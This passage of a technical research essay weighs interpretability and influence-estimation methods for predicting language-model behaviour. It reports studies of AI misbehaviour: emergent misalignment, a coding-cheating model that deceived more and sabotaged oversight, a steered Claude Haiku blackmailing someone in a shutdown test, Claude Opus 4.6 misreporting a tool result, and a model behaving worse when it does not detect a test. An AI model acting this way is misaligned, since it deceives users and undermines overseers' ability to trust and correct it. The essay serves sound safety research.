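A monitor reads text, so its prompt and test cases do not depend on the weights. The laboratory should still repeat the tests, since the new model may write its reasoning differently. Repeating them takes another 73 H100-hours.

A transcoder depends on the model's weights, but it doesn't have to be retrained from scratch when they change. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned every tool in their release, including the cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest models, and report that this made training converge faster. If a tenth of the original tokens were enough, updating the invented model's transcoder would take 135,000 H100-hours. Someone would also have to check whether the old feature labels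 still fitted.

This probably works only between similar checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) studies the matrix that turns a model's final activations into scores for the next token, at 32 points during the training of a 160-million-parameter model. A sparse autoencoder trained on the last checkpoint failed on the early ones. Dictionaries designed to span all the checkpoints kept one list of features throughout, but needed separate encoder and decoder weights for each checkpoint. Those checkpoints cover a whole training run, so they differ far more than two releases of a finished model do. A model with a different width or number of layers would need a new transcoder.

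Stored gradients are the hardest to reuse, because a gradient and its curvature estimate both describe how the loss changes around one particular set of weights. After further training, the old index describes a model that the laboratory no longer uses. It might still give a rough answer if the weights had moved only a little, but the laboratory would have to recalculate at least a sample to be sure.

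The table compares the fixed costs for one checkpoint and for ten, assuming that each update to the transcoder uses a tenth of the original tokens.

| Approach | First checkpoint (H100-hours) | Each later checkpoint (H100-hours) | Total for ten (H100-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace monitor | 73 | 73 | 730 |
| Influence, fine-tuning data | 670 | 670 | 6,700 |
| Circuit analysis | 1.35 million | 135,000 | 2.6 million |
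| Influence, all pretraining data | 13.3 million | 13.3 million | 133 million |

Searching the full corpus costs ten times as much as circuit analysis for one checkpoint and about fifty times as much for ten checkpoints. If every transcoder had to be trained from scratch, the ratio would stay at ten.

Training already calculates gradients, so a laboratory could try to save them as it goes. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that does this without changes to the training code. At each layer, the library records the inputs and the gradients at the outputs, which are enough to reconstruct each example's gradient exactly. For a weight matrix 16,384 numbers wide, compressing each side to 64 adds about 0.3% to the training compute, or 35,000 H100-hours for the whole run.

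But these gradients were computed at different points in training, from a nearly untrained network for the first documents to an almost finished model for the last. Methods that track influence throughout training can use them, but the standard formula requires every gradient to be computed at the same weights. The library therefore reuses saved gradients only when they come from the checkpoints a method requires.

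Gradients from the final weights may miss the documents from which a model learned very common facts. Chang and colleagues suspect that the model learns such facts early, so these documents have only small gradients by the end of training. Covering several checkpoints might recover them, but each extra checkpoint would take another 13.3 million H100-hours.

An index also ties the laboratory to one way of scoring documents. With the usual training loss, a token that the model already predicts confidently contributes almost nothing to the gradient, even if it states the relevant fact. Yu and colleagues changed the loss to remove this effect and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. On their benchmark, these changes raised the share of correct documents recovered by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. A laboratory that had stored one summed gradient per sequence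 couldn't apply either change without another full pass over its documents. Storing a separate gradient for every token would have allowed the changes later, but would have increased the index from 1.3 petabytes to 2.6 exabytes.

### If the assumptions are wrong by a factor of ten

Reading a given text with the monitor takes about 82,000 times less arithmetic than building a capped graph of it, so the monitor would still take far less after almost any error in these estimates. If the monitor were as large as the model, and graphs took a tenth of the calculated arithmetic, the ratio would still be over 800.

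The formula is more likely to underestimate the compute a graph needs than to overestimate it. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a graph for a simple question about an image, with at most 7,500 features, took 20 minutes on one H100. The models were multimodal versions of Gemma 3, which have between 4 and 27 billion parameters. If the prompt was about 300 tokens long, the formula gives between 36 seconds and four minutes, depending on the model's size. If the invented model's graphs needed ten times the calculated compute, a capped graph of 1,000 tokens would take 18 H100-hours and one of 100,000 tokens about 1,800.

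The gradient pass is the most reliable of the large estimates, because it follows directly from the compute used in training. The measured pass over OLMo 3 7B took 68 hours, compared with the formula's 53. Software can make a bigger difference, as Liu and colleagues report that their library processes on average 3.2 times as much data per second as the fastest alternative on the same hardware. They ran it on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four H200 chips, but each run covered only 512 sequences of 512 tokens. The invented model's corpus is 76 million times larger than each run's. A laboratory can get well below 13.3 million H100-hours only by searching less text or by accepting gradients from earlier in training.

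The transcoder estimate is much less certain. If it is ten times too low, the transcoder would need about as much compute as the gradient pass. Draye and colleagues' measured run took nearly seven times as long as the formula implies, and at that ratio the invented model's transcoder would take about 9 million H100-hours. Sparse kernels could in principle cut the formula's estimate by up to a factor of 50, to about 27,000 H100-hours.

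The number of features could matter even more. The invented model may well need more than 30 million features to match even the imperfect reconstruction Anthropic achieved on Haiku. Ten times as many features and ten times as much training text would raise the compute by a factor of 100, to 135 million H100-hours. Circuit analysis would then take ten times as much compute as either searching the entire pretraining corpus or training the model.

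## Has looking inside models predicted behaviour on new inputs?

Looking inside models has produced some successful predictions, but mostly about small models or about behaviour that researchers already knew to look for. The best results come from single features, or from directions in a model's activations that stand for one variable or trait. These take much less effort to find than whole circuits. Researchers have used attribution graphs to explain surprising outputs, even from a frontier model, but nobody seems to have published a case of using one to forecast how such a model would behave on a new kind of input.

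### Spotting wrong answers on unfamiliar prompts

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether knowing how a model solves a task helps predict when it will get unfamiliar versions wrong. The paper uses Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and five tasks. In one task, PriceTag, the model must say whether an item's cost lies between two limits. Changing the currency format, for example from dollars to lira, lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%, although it should make no difference.

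The team began with published accounts of how models solve each task. Each account names intermediate variables that the model has to compute. To find where the network holds a variable, the researchers searched for a set of directions Q in its activations and tested them by swapping values between two prompts:

```
r_new = (I − QᵀQ) · r_base + QᵀQ · r_source
```

r_base and r_source are the activations on the first and second prompts. The formula replaces only the part of r_base that lies along Q. If Q holds the variable, the model's answer to the first prompt should change as the second prompt's value implies.

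The most successful method, counterfactual simulation, uses the same swap to judge whether the model's answer to a new prompt is right. It inserts the variable's value from the new prompt into several familiar prompts and checks whether the outputs agree with that answer. If they often disagree, the model probably didn't reach its answer in the usual way, and the answer is more likely to be wrong.

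Huang and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods. One uses the model's confidence, which is the probability it gave to its own answer. The other is a probe trained on familiar prompts to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the prompt's last token. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For confidence, the table shows the best of four variants.

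| Task and change | Confidence | Probe, familiar prompts | Probe, changed prompts | Counterfactual simulation, changed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, new currency format | 0.631 | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object identification (choosing between names in a sentence), new language | 0.767 | 0.822 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL (factual recall), new examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.895 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
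| MMLU (multiple choice), distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.804 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP (following an instruction), rephrased prompt | 0.739 | 0.940 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of the 10 changed settings, and its average score was 13.84% higher than earlier methods'. The probe scored very well on familiar prompts but often failed on changed ones. When the researchers rephrased the indirect-object prompts, its score fell to 0.444, which is worse than guessing.

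This is strong evidence that knowledge of a mechanism can carry over to new inputs, but the method doesn't quite forecast behaviour, because it has to run the model on each new prompt and use its answer. Nobody could have used it to predict in advance that a lira sign would lower accuracy by five percentage points. It also works only if someone has already worked out the mechanism. The advantage is small on MMLU, whose 57 subjects share little except the multiple-choice format. Researchers don't have a comparably well-tested account of how a model comes to deceive someone.

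Huang and colleagues also found that the better their swaps controlled the output, the better the same directions generally predicted errors. But some variables in early layers controlled the output strongly and predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is correct.

Autoencoder features that are not tied to a known mechanism have a weaker record on this kind of test. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that probes on sparse-autoencoder features generalised worse to new inputs than simple linear probes. This is compatible with the result from Huang's team, because they chose directions for their role in a particular task, while an autoencoder learns its features from general text.

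### Features and directions for bad personas

Much of the research on emergent misalignment shows that researchers can control the behaviour, which is different from predicting it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered four open models by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and it could also return misaligned models to nearly normal behaviour. But the researchers chose the multiple themselves. To predict the result of fine-tuning, they would need to know how much a given dataset will strengthen the feature.

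Wang and colleagues came closer to a prediction with the "toxic persona" feature they found in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on one layer and did not trace any circuits. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad data. Misalignment appeared in their tests only when insecure code made up 75% of the coding set, or when incorrect advice made up 25% of the health set. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5%, so someone monitoring it could have warned that more of the same data would cause misalignment.

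But the researchers did not make that forecast in advance, and they measured the feature only after fine-tuning. They had also chosen the feature by studying misaligned models, so it is not very surprising that it perfectly separated the aligned models in their study from the misaligned ones.

A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks gives better evidence. It scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the toxic persona feature was more active than before, and other tests found more deception and more sabotage of oversight. So a feature chosen for one kind of misbehaviour also detected a related kind that the main test missed.

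Wang and colleagues also tried to find the important features without prompts that bring out misalignment. They ranked features only by how much their activity on the fine-tuning data had changed, and the toxic persona feature and three sarcastic persona features still ranked in the top 100. An auditor could read descriptions of 100 features in a day or two. However, the researchers did not know how well the next step, showing which features cause harm, would work if nobody knew what harm to test for. They also describe their case as relatively easy, since the misbehaviour was known and simple to grade, and the fine-tuning was brief.

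*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* avoids this timing problem because its directions exist before fine-tuning, so they can't just describe damage already done. It also compares their effects with those of random directions.

Persona vectors are more useful for forecasting because they start from a trait instead of a known failure. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can extract one from nothing more than a description of the trait in ordinary language. The vector is a difference between two averages:

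```
persona vector = mean activations with the trait − mean activations without it
```

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a character trait. A laboratory can compute it from the original model, then check how strongly a training set points in that direction before training on it. In 2025, Anthropic used persona vectors to forecast shifts in a model's traits from its training data. Of the examples here, this is the closest to a real prediction of generalisation because the forecast comes before the fine-tuning, although it uses directions rather than circuits.

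The method also takes little compute. If each of the 6,000 insecure-code examples were 500 tokens long, an H100 could run them all once through a 70-billion-parameter model in about 14 minutes. The same activations could be compared with vectors for hundreds of traits. The main weakness is that a laboratory could miss a failure that nobody had thought to describe, though a vector for malice might well have flagged the insecure code.

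### Using connections between features

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) tests whether circuits add anything to features by examining features that look alike but have different effects. For example, when Claude is asked for the colour of grass, two features for "green" are active, but only one of them changes the answer to "Red" when suppressed. The other connects to later features for colour codes in software.

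The researchers inferred from those connections that the second feature should matter when someone asks for the code for green. When they suppressed the feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). This was a prediction about a new input, but it concerned the effect of interfering with the model, and it was only one example.

They then collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature had an effect on a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be that one. The score is 0 if the right feature always comes first, and random ordering would average 0.5.

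| Information given to Opus 4.7 | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate the feature | 0.457 |
| Those texts, plus the tokens the feature promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts, plus the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, using all the information would improve the right feature's average position from about 2.8 to about 2.4, compared with 3 for random guessing. The connections helped a little, but 10 groups are too few to measure the gain precisely. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

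The team also tried the idea on several features for "desperation" in Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Haiku normally recognises the test and refuses to take part. Only one feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than just discussing it, and only that feature led the model to blackmail the person when the researchers strengthened it. This could help a laboratory decide which feature to monitor, but the laboratory would still have to find out which real situations activate the feature strongly enough to affect the model's behaviour.

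### How faithful are attribution graphs?

An attribution graph can support a prediction only if its arrows match causes and effects in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on 20 prompts by switching off each feature in a graph and recording how later features changed. The rank correlation between the effects the graph implied and the effects they measured averaged 0.72, so the graphs were fairly accurate about which effects were large and which were small. This measure ignores whether an effect is positive or negative. The researchers also built and tested the graphs on the same prompts, so the result doesn't show how well the graphs predict effects on new prompts.

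A second test compared the original model with the local replacement model, which is rebuilt from transcoder features for a single prompt. The researchers applied the same disturbance to both and tracked its effects through the layers. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew significantly over later layers, where the match in direction worsened gradually and the size of the effects could become completely wrong. The researchers had frozen attention in both models, so the test did not capture errors from ignoring changes in attention.

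Larger transcoders imitated the model's activations better than smaller ones did, but they predicted the direction of these effects only about as accurately, or slightly less so, and predicted their size less accurately. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the size errors come from a normalisation step that the local model keeps fixed.

A transcoder can also produce the right activations by the wrong mechanism. The researchers point out that even a transcoder that made no errors on its training text might have learned a different function from the model's and be badly wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Predicting how a model generalises means predicting its behaviour on such inputs.

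Interventions on the original model can catch some of these mistakes, and in the researchers' case studies the features usually had the expected effects. But these checks were coarse, because the researchers typically changed several features at once, looked only at whether later activity rose or fell, and chose the layer where the effect was largest. A graph could pass such a test and still be too inaccurate to predict how the model would respond to a slightly different prompt.

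### From one prompt to the next

A graph covers only one prompt, and the answer to another prompt may depend on features that were inactive on the first. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are suppressed by names it knows. These features are inactive when someone asks about Michael Jordan, so they don't appear in the graph by default, but they matter when the question is about the invented "Michael Batkin". Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts with known and unknown names, which means they already had a good idea of what to look for.

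The mechanism a model uses for addition can hold beyond a single prompt. The connections between features across all sums of two numbers below 100 formed a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59. For example, features for one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 promote answers ending in 5, whatever the other digits are. A researcher who knew this could predict part of how the model handles a sum they had not traced, though addition is more orderly than most tasks.

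The original graphs could not explain why attention moved information from one token to another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, partly repaired this in July 2025. An attention head (one of the units that make up an attention layer) gives each earlier token a score, and tokens with higher scores pass on more information. The new method splits the score into contributions from pairs of features:

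```
score = Σ_i Σ_j  a_i · a_j · (v_iᵀ · W_QK · v_j)  +  bias and error terms
```

Features i are active at the token the head attends from, and features j at the earlier token it might attend to. The a terms are their activations, the v terms are their directions, and W_QK contains the head's weights.

This explained more of how Haiku answered the question about when the Second World War ended. The heads attend to options that carry a "correct answer" feature, and when the researchers moved this feature from 1945 to another option, Haiku changed its answer. They still couldn't fully explain how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid some of the inputs.

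Another set of heads suggests how circuits might one day support predictions. Some of these heads respond when two things fit together, such as "banana" and "yellow", and others respond when they clash, such as "banana" and "red". The researchers found that the same heads also helped Haiku judge whether 18 + 5 = 23. This would have been a prediction about new inputs if they had first named other kinds of statement that the heads would check, and then tested them. They say more work is needed to find out how general the heads are.

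The repair also has drawbacks. It replaces the transcoder with sparse autoencoders at every layer, so effects through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt studied. Researchers still have to look by hand for cases where a feature matters because it stops a head from attending somewhere.

### What Anthropic learned about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) shows how a company has used these methods on a frontier model before release. During automated tests, the model sometimes misreported tool outputs. In one case, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a mathematics problem, but Claude claimed the tool had returned 491, the correct answer.

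Features related to deception were active, so the researchers asked whether Claude meant to mislead the user. An attribution graph suggested instead that Claude had worked out 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool, and that attention to this earlier result outweighed attention to the tool's output when it wrote its reply.

The graph helped here, because the features alone had suggested a more worrying explanation, but it did not fully settle the question. After Claude wrote 491, features for deception and mistakes became active. An activation oracle, a version of Claude trained to describe activations in words, also described the reply as deceptive. Anthropic concluded that Claude had not planned to deceive anyone, but that it then recognised its report was misleading.

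The researchers used the graph to explain one instance of a behaviour that automated tests had already found, so this was not a prediction. They also considered whether the behaviour might spread to other forms of deception, as in emergent misalignment. They had no evidence that it did but said it was a theoretical concern, and they could not determine from the graph whether it would happen.

Another experiment in the system card, which used directions instead of a graph, comes closer to a forecast. Claude can often detect when it is being tested, so it might behave worse in real use. To investigate this, the researchers compared activations on prompts describing a test with those on prompts describing an ordinary conversation, then suppressed the difference. Claude then cooperated moderately more with misuse and harmful instructions. In separate tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone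 for a crime, its rate of misbehaviour stayed near zero.

Anthropic says this suggests, to some extent, that Claude may assist with harmful misuse more often in realistic conditions than in its ordinary tests. The company could in principle check this against records of real use. Another possible explanation is that wondering whether a request is a test is part of how Claude recognises misuse, and that it might do the same with real users. Suppressing that ability would then make Claude seem more willing to assist with misuse than it is. The intervention was also incomplete, since in the blackmail test the activation oracle still often found signs that Claude knew it was being tested.

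## Has influence estimation predicted what training data will do?

In a few fine-tuning experiments on small models, influence scores have predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly. For pretraining, the best published predictions are only a little better than chance, and nobody appears to have checked a prediction by retraining a frontier model.

An influence score predicts the effect of changing the training data, so anyone with the compute to retrain the model can check it. But researchers usually test small random changes, while developers mostly want to know about large deliberate ones.

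### Checking the scores by retraining

The standard measure of accuracy is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers remove a random subset of the training data, retrain the model and record how much an output changes. They predict this change by adding up the removed documents' influence scores and reversing the sign. They repeat this for many subsets and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes.

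Suppose a corpus has four documents, whose influence scores for one completion are 0.30 for A, 0.10 for B, 0.05 for C and −0.20 for D. Removing A and B should lower the completion's log-probability by 0.40. The table gives invented results for removing each of the six pairs, ranked from the largest fall to the largest rise.

| Removed | Predicted change | Actual change | Predicted rank | Actual rank | Squared difference in rank |
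|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.40 | −0.22 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A and C | −0.35 | −0.25 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | −0.15 | −0.02 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| A and D | −0.10 | −0.12 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| B and D | +0.10 | +0.03 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| C and D | +0.15 | −0.05 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

With n subsets and squared rank differences d², the score is

```
LDS = 1 − 6 · Σd² / ( n · (n² − 1) ) = 1 − (6 × 12) / (6 × 35) = 0.66
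```

A score of 1 means the predicted order is exactly right, and 0 means it is no better than random. The score ignores the size of the changes, so it doesn't matter that the prediction for A and B was nearly twice the true fall. Real tests typically use 100 to 300 subsets and average the score over many queries.

An LDS is easier to interpret as the chance of correctly predicting which of two retrained models will give the output a higher probability. If the predicted and actual changes are jointly normal, an LDS of 0.5 means being right 67% of the time.

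### Accuracy and its price

Dagli and colleagues tested STRIDE, which trains small add-ons instead of calculating gradients, on four pretrained language models. The table shows average scores over 500 queries. AirRep and GTE both turn texts into lists of numbers and compare the lists, but AirRep's encoder has learned to predict influence.

| Method | 286 million parameters | 537 million | 897 million | 1.38 billion |
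|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 |
| AirRep | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | Not feasible |
| LoGra | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| GTE | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 |
| TF-IDF | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.089 |

STRIDE scored highest at every model size, but TF-IDF, which only counts shared words and doesn't use the model at all, scored about half as high. The results also varied widely. For the largest model, the reported spread around STRIDE's average was ±0.131. On a fine-tuned model with 500 million parameters, STRIDE scored between 0.16 and 0.24 on three instruction datasets. AirRep reached 0.46 on a safety dataset, but that figure is very uncertain because it was calculated from only five subsets.

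Much better predictions are possible. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the influence of each example exactly instead of approximating the curvature of the loss. If w_i is the weight of example i in training, with 1 for normal and 0 for removed, the predicted output is

```
f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σ_i (w_i − 1) · ∂f/∂w_i
∂f/∂w_i = Σ_t (∂f/∂s[t+1]) · (∂s[t+1]/∂w_i)
```

Here s[t+1] is the state of the model and the training algorithm after step t. The second line adds up the example's effect through every training step that used it. To calculate this sum, the software works backward through the whole training run, reloading or recomputing each earlier state.

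Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma 2B, an open model from Google, then retrained it repeatedly, each time leaving out a random 1% of the examples. MAGIC's average LDS was 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than random guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes almost exactly, but the other two methods got the order of magnitude wrong.

The test's set-up may explain part of this gap. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the data, so two runs on the same data give different models. Ilyas and Engstrom kept these choices fixed and predicted how one run would have changed, whereas the older methods try to predict the average over many runs.

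However, each query needs a "replay", which takes three to five times as much computing as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPELL, a method that needs fewer replays because it measures weighted combinations of queries and estimates each query's scores from the results. The paper tests SPELL on a language model with 92 million parameters and 2,048 fine-tuning examples, retraining the model 300 times for each removal fraction. The table compares these results with the others. It assumes that each replay takes as much computing as three to five training runs, and leaves out an extra forward calculation that SPELL needs for each replay.

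| Method | Model and stage | LDS | Chance of ranking two retrained models correctly | Compute for 500 queries, in training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 1.38 billion, pretraining | 0.11 | 54% | 0.6 |
| STRIDE | 1.38 billion, pretraining | 0.17 | 56% | 0.1 |
| SPELL, 50 replays | 92 million, fine-tuning | 0.39 | 63% | 150–250 |
| SPELL, 100 replays | 92 million, fine-tuning | 0.55 | 69% | 300–500 |
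| MAGIC, 500 replays | 92 million, fine-tuning | 0.995 | 97% | 1,500–2,500 |
| MAGIC | Gemma 2B, fine-tuning | 0.97 | 93% | 1,500–2,500 |

The pretraining and fine-tuning rows are not directly comparable, because a fine-tuning run is short and starts from an already trained model. But the SPELL and MAGIC results on the 92-million-parameter model come from the same experiment, and there accuracy falls quickly with fewer replays.

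Retraining is a serious alternative to MAGIC, given how much compute a MAGIC replay takes. One retraining run gives the exact effect of one change to the data on every possible query, whereas a replay approximates the effect of every possible small change on one query. The replay is therefore worth running only when someone wants to compare many changes.

In the insecure-code experiment from the first section, for example, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on the examples once would take about 0.7 H100-hours on the earlier assumptions, and an exact influence calculation for one answer would take two to four. Training the model and asking it the questions would have taken less compute. The influence scores would have been more useful afterwards, for finding the examples responsible for the model's answers.

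A good influence estimate would be most valuable when retraining is infeasible, as it is for the pretraining of a frontier model. For the hypothetical 200-billion-parameter model, one exact query would take between 40 and 67 million H100-hours. An LDS test with 100 models, each trained on half of the corpus, would take about 670 million H100-hours, or nine months on 100,000 H100s. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced the replay technique, reports using it on models of up to 2 billion parameters.

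### Predicting when a mechanism forms

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) combined influence estimation with the study of a model's internal parts. They looked for the training data behind induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, an induction head makes "B" more likely. The researchers calculated how much each training sample influenced a head's ability to do this, using only that head's weights.

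They then retrained four small Pythia models (14 to 160 million parameters) through the period in which these heads form. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, made the heads form later, and adding copies of those samples made them form sooner. Removing or copying the same number of random samples had almost no effect.

Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive, including LaTeX, XML and strings of meaningless characters. The researchers had a language model extract patterns from the 14-million-parameter model's top 2,000 samples and write scripts to generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this text raised the induction score of all four models by 10% to 16%. The largest model's score rose from 0.508 to 0.558, compared with 0.521 when the added text was based on its own influential samples.

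This was a real prediction about new data and models larger than the one analysed. But the mechanism was simple and well known, and the influential data changed only how fast it formed. The models eventually reached similar scores with or without those samples. Induction heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples, so a developer could not have used this ranking to stop the heads from forming. The researchers also traced influence in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but could not afford to retrain them.

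### What influential documents show about generalisation

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues compared models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Influential training sequences often shared words with the query in the smaller models, but were more often related to it in meaning in the larger ones, as the scene with Hal was to the query about shutdown. This suggests that a larger model can apply what it learns from a text to prompts that share little of its wording, which would make a dataset's effects harder to predict by reading it.

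Their tests with the invented Republic of Astrobia led to a more specific prediction. Rewording a training sentence left much of its influence intact, but influence fell almost to zero when the sentence gave the president's name before the description instead of after it. A model that learns "X is Y" should therefore often fail to answer questions that start from Y. Berglund, Tong and colleagues found this failure in models they fine-tuned on invented facts, and published the result the following month in *The Reversal Curse*. They were not testing the influence scores, but their results are consistent with those scores.

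Ruis and colleagues studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical reasoning questions, and searched about 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining data for documents that influenced the answers. A document that influenced the answer to one reasoning question tended to have a similar influence on answers to other questions of the same type with different numbers. This was mostly not true for factual questions.

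| Finding | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with the method, in code or mathematics, in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from these documents rather than retrieving answers. If so, a developer could predict that adding worked examples of a procedure would help a model apply it to numbers that aren't in the examples. The researchers did not test this by changing the pretraining data. They did check the influence scores on fine-tuning data, where removing the most influential documents lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy significantly more than removing random ones.

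They also consider whether the models rely on rare documents missing from the sample studied. They think this is unlikely, partly because many intermediate answers were in the sample but were not influential. Similar-looking questions that needed no reasoning also mostly did not show the same correlations.

### Explaining unwanted behaviour

Influence scores have helped researchers control emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, wrong and assertive examples tended to score higher, but choosing examples for these qualities worked less well than choosing them by influence score.

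The most influential examples also differed between models. A laboratory therefore cannot assume that a ranking from a small, cheap model will identify the most influential examples for a larger one.

*Concept Influence* reports similar success on artificial misalignment datasets and a real post-training dataset. Removing small groups of influential examples reliably reduced misalignment. Gradient-based methods did best when the training data were very different from the test questions, which is encouraging for predicting generalisation. Ordinary influence functions gave high scores to examples with relevant syntax, while the paper's method, which uses interpretable concepts, found examples closer in meaning to the unwanted behaviour.

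Both sets of experiments tested predictions by retraining, but about misbehaviour that researchers already knew and could use as a target.

### Where the estimates may fail

Critics have argued since at least 2021 that influence estimates for neural networks are fragile, because the approximations assume a much simpler loss than these networks have. MAGIC's results suggest that this fragility comes mostly from the approximations rather than from the idea of influence.

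Even an exact calculation requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights has a small, regular effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, though developers can often modify them to make them smooth. Predictions also get worse as the change to the data grows. On an image classifier, MAGIC's LDS fell from 0.91 with 1% of the data removed to 0.78 with 5% removed. A straight-line estimate from a small change could easily miss a threshold like the one OpenAI found for insecure code.

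Frontier models also go through several stages of training. Ruis and colleagues used answers from fine-tuned models but calculated document gradients on the pretrained versions, and ignored the fine-tuning data. The kinds of data that matter can change even within pretraining. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each example moved Pythia models towards their final weights. Literature contributed more early in training, and science and technology contributed more later.

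Saved checkpoints can capture some of this history. Nishida and colleagues used checkpoints from a 70-million-parameter model to estimate movement towards the final weights. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.62 with the exact values early in training and 0.95 late in training. But they did not measure the effect on any particular behaviour, or retrain the models to check what removing examples would do.

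Influence is harder to estimate in reinforcement learning because the model generates its own training data. If a developer removed one early attempt, the model would change slightly and make different attempts afterwards. The standard formula treats the later attempts as fixed, so it leaves out this effect. A researcher could calculate influence within a single round, before the model produces new attempts, but that would not show the effect on the finished model. Dagli and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work, and *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) is about the limits of attribution in this setting.

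Influence may also be spread over too many documents for removal to work. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2025 experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 21%.

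Part of the answer is that much of the harmful influence in the same experiment came from particular tokens inside otherwise ordinary documents. The influence scores were useful, but the researchers had been removing whole documents rather than these tokens. Penalising about 2% of tokens during pretraining reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to 1 billion parameters, with little loss of fluency.

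In a more troubling case, known as subliminal learning, Cloud, Le and colleagues in 2025 gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on these numbers also came to prefer owls, although the data contained no references to owls. Misalignment could spread in the same way, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with negative associations. The effect generally occurred only when the teacher and student started from the same base model.

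Gradients could in principle detect this, because they measure what a training step does to the weights rather than what the text means. Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a small training step on the teacher's output moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher. But a text filter would discard the number sequences before they were scored, and a person who read the top-ranked examples would find nothing about owls. The effect might also be spread over thousands of examples. A developer would have to trust the dataset's total score without being able to explain it.

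### Choosing future training data

Matlin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge attribution by whether it improves decisions about pretraining. A document that taught a model something may be useless once the model has learned it, while another may become useful only later. High influence in the past therefore does not by itself justify including more of the same data. They want researchers to use attribution to find general properties of useful data, then test those properties on new text.

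They also want methods to be compared using equal computing power. If a laboratory uses computing power to find influential data, the competing method should get the same amount for more training or other experiments. This standard is hard to meet for anything that takes as much computation as a full search of a pretraining corpus. Attribution is more likely to meet it if researchers can find a useful property on a small model and apply it to a large one, as Chen, Luo and Pan did with repetitive text.

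An experiment by Dagli and colleagues shows why influence estimation should also be compared with methods that need less compute. They used several methods to choose 1,000 fine-tuning examples from 100,000 for each of 66 tasks, then trained a model on each selection. The average score was 43.0 with random selection, 49.7 with STRIDE and 49.9 with LoGra. TF-IDF, a simple text search, scored 49.5, which was nearly all of the improvement over random selection.

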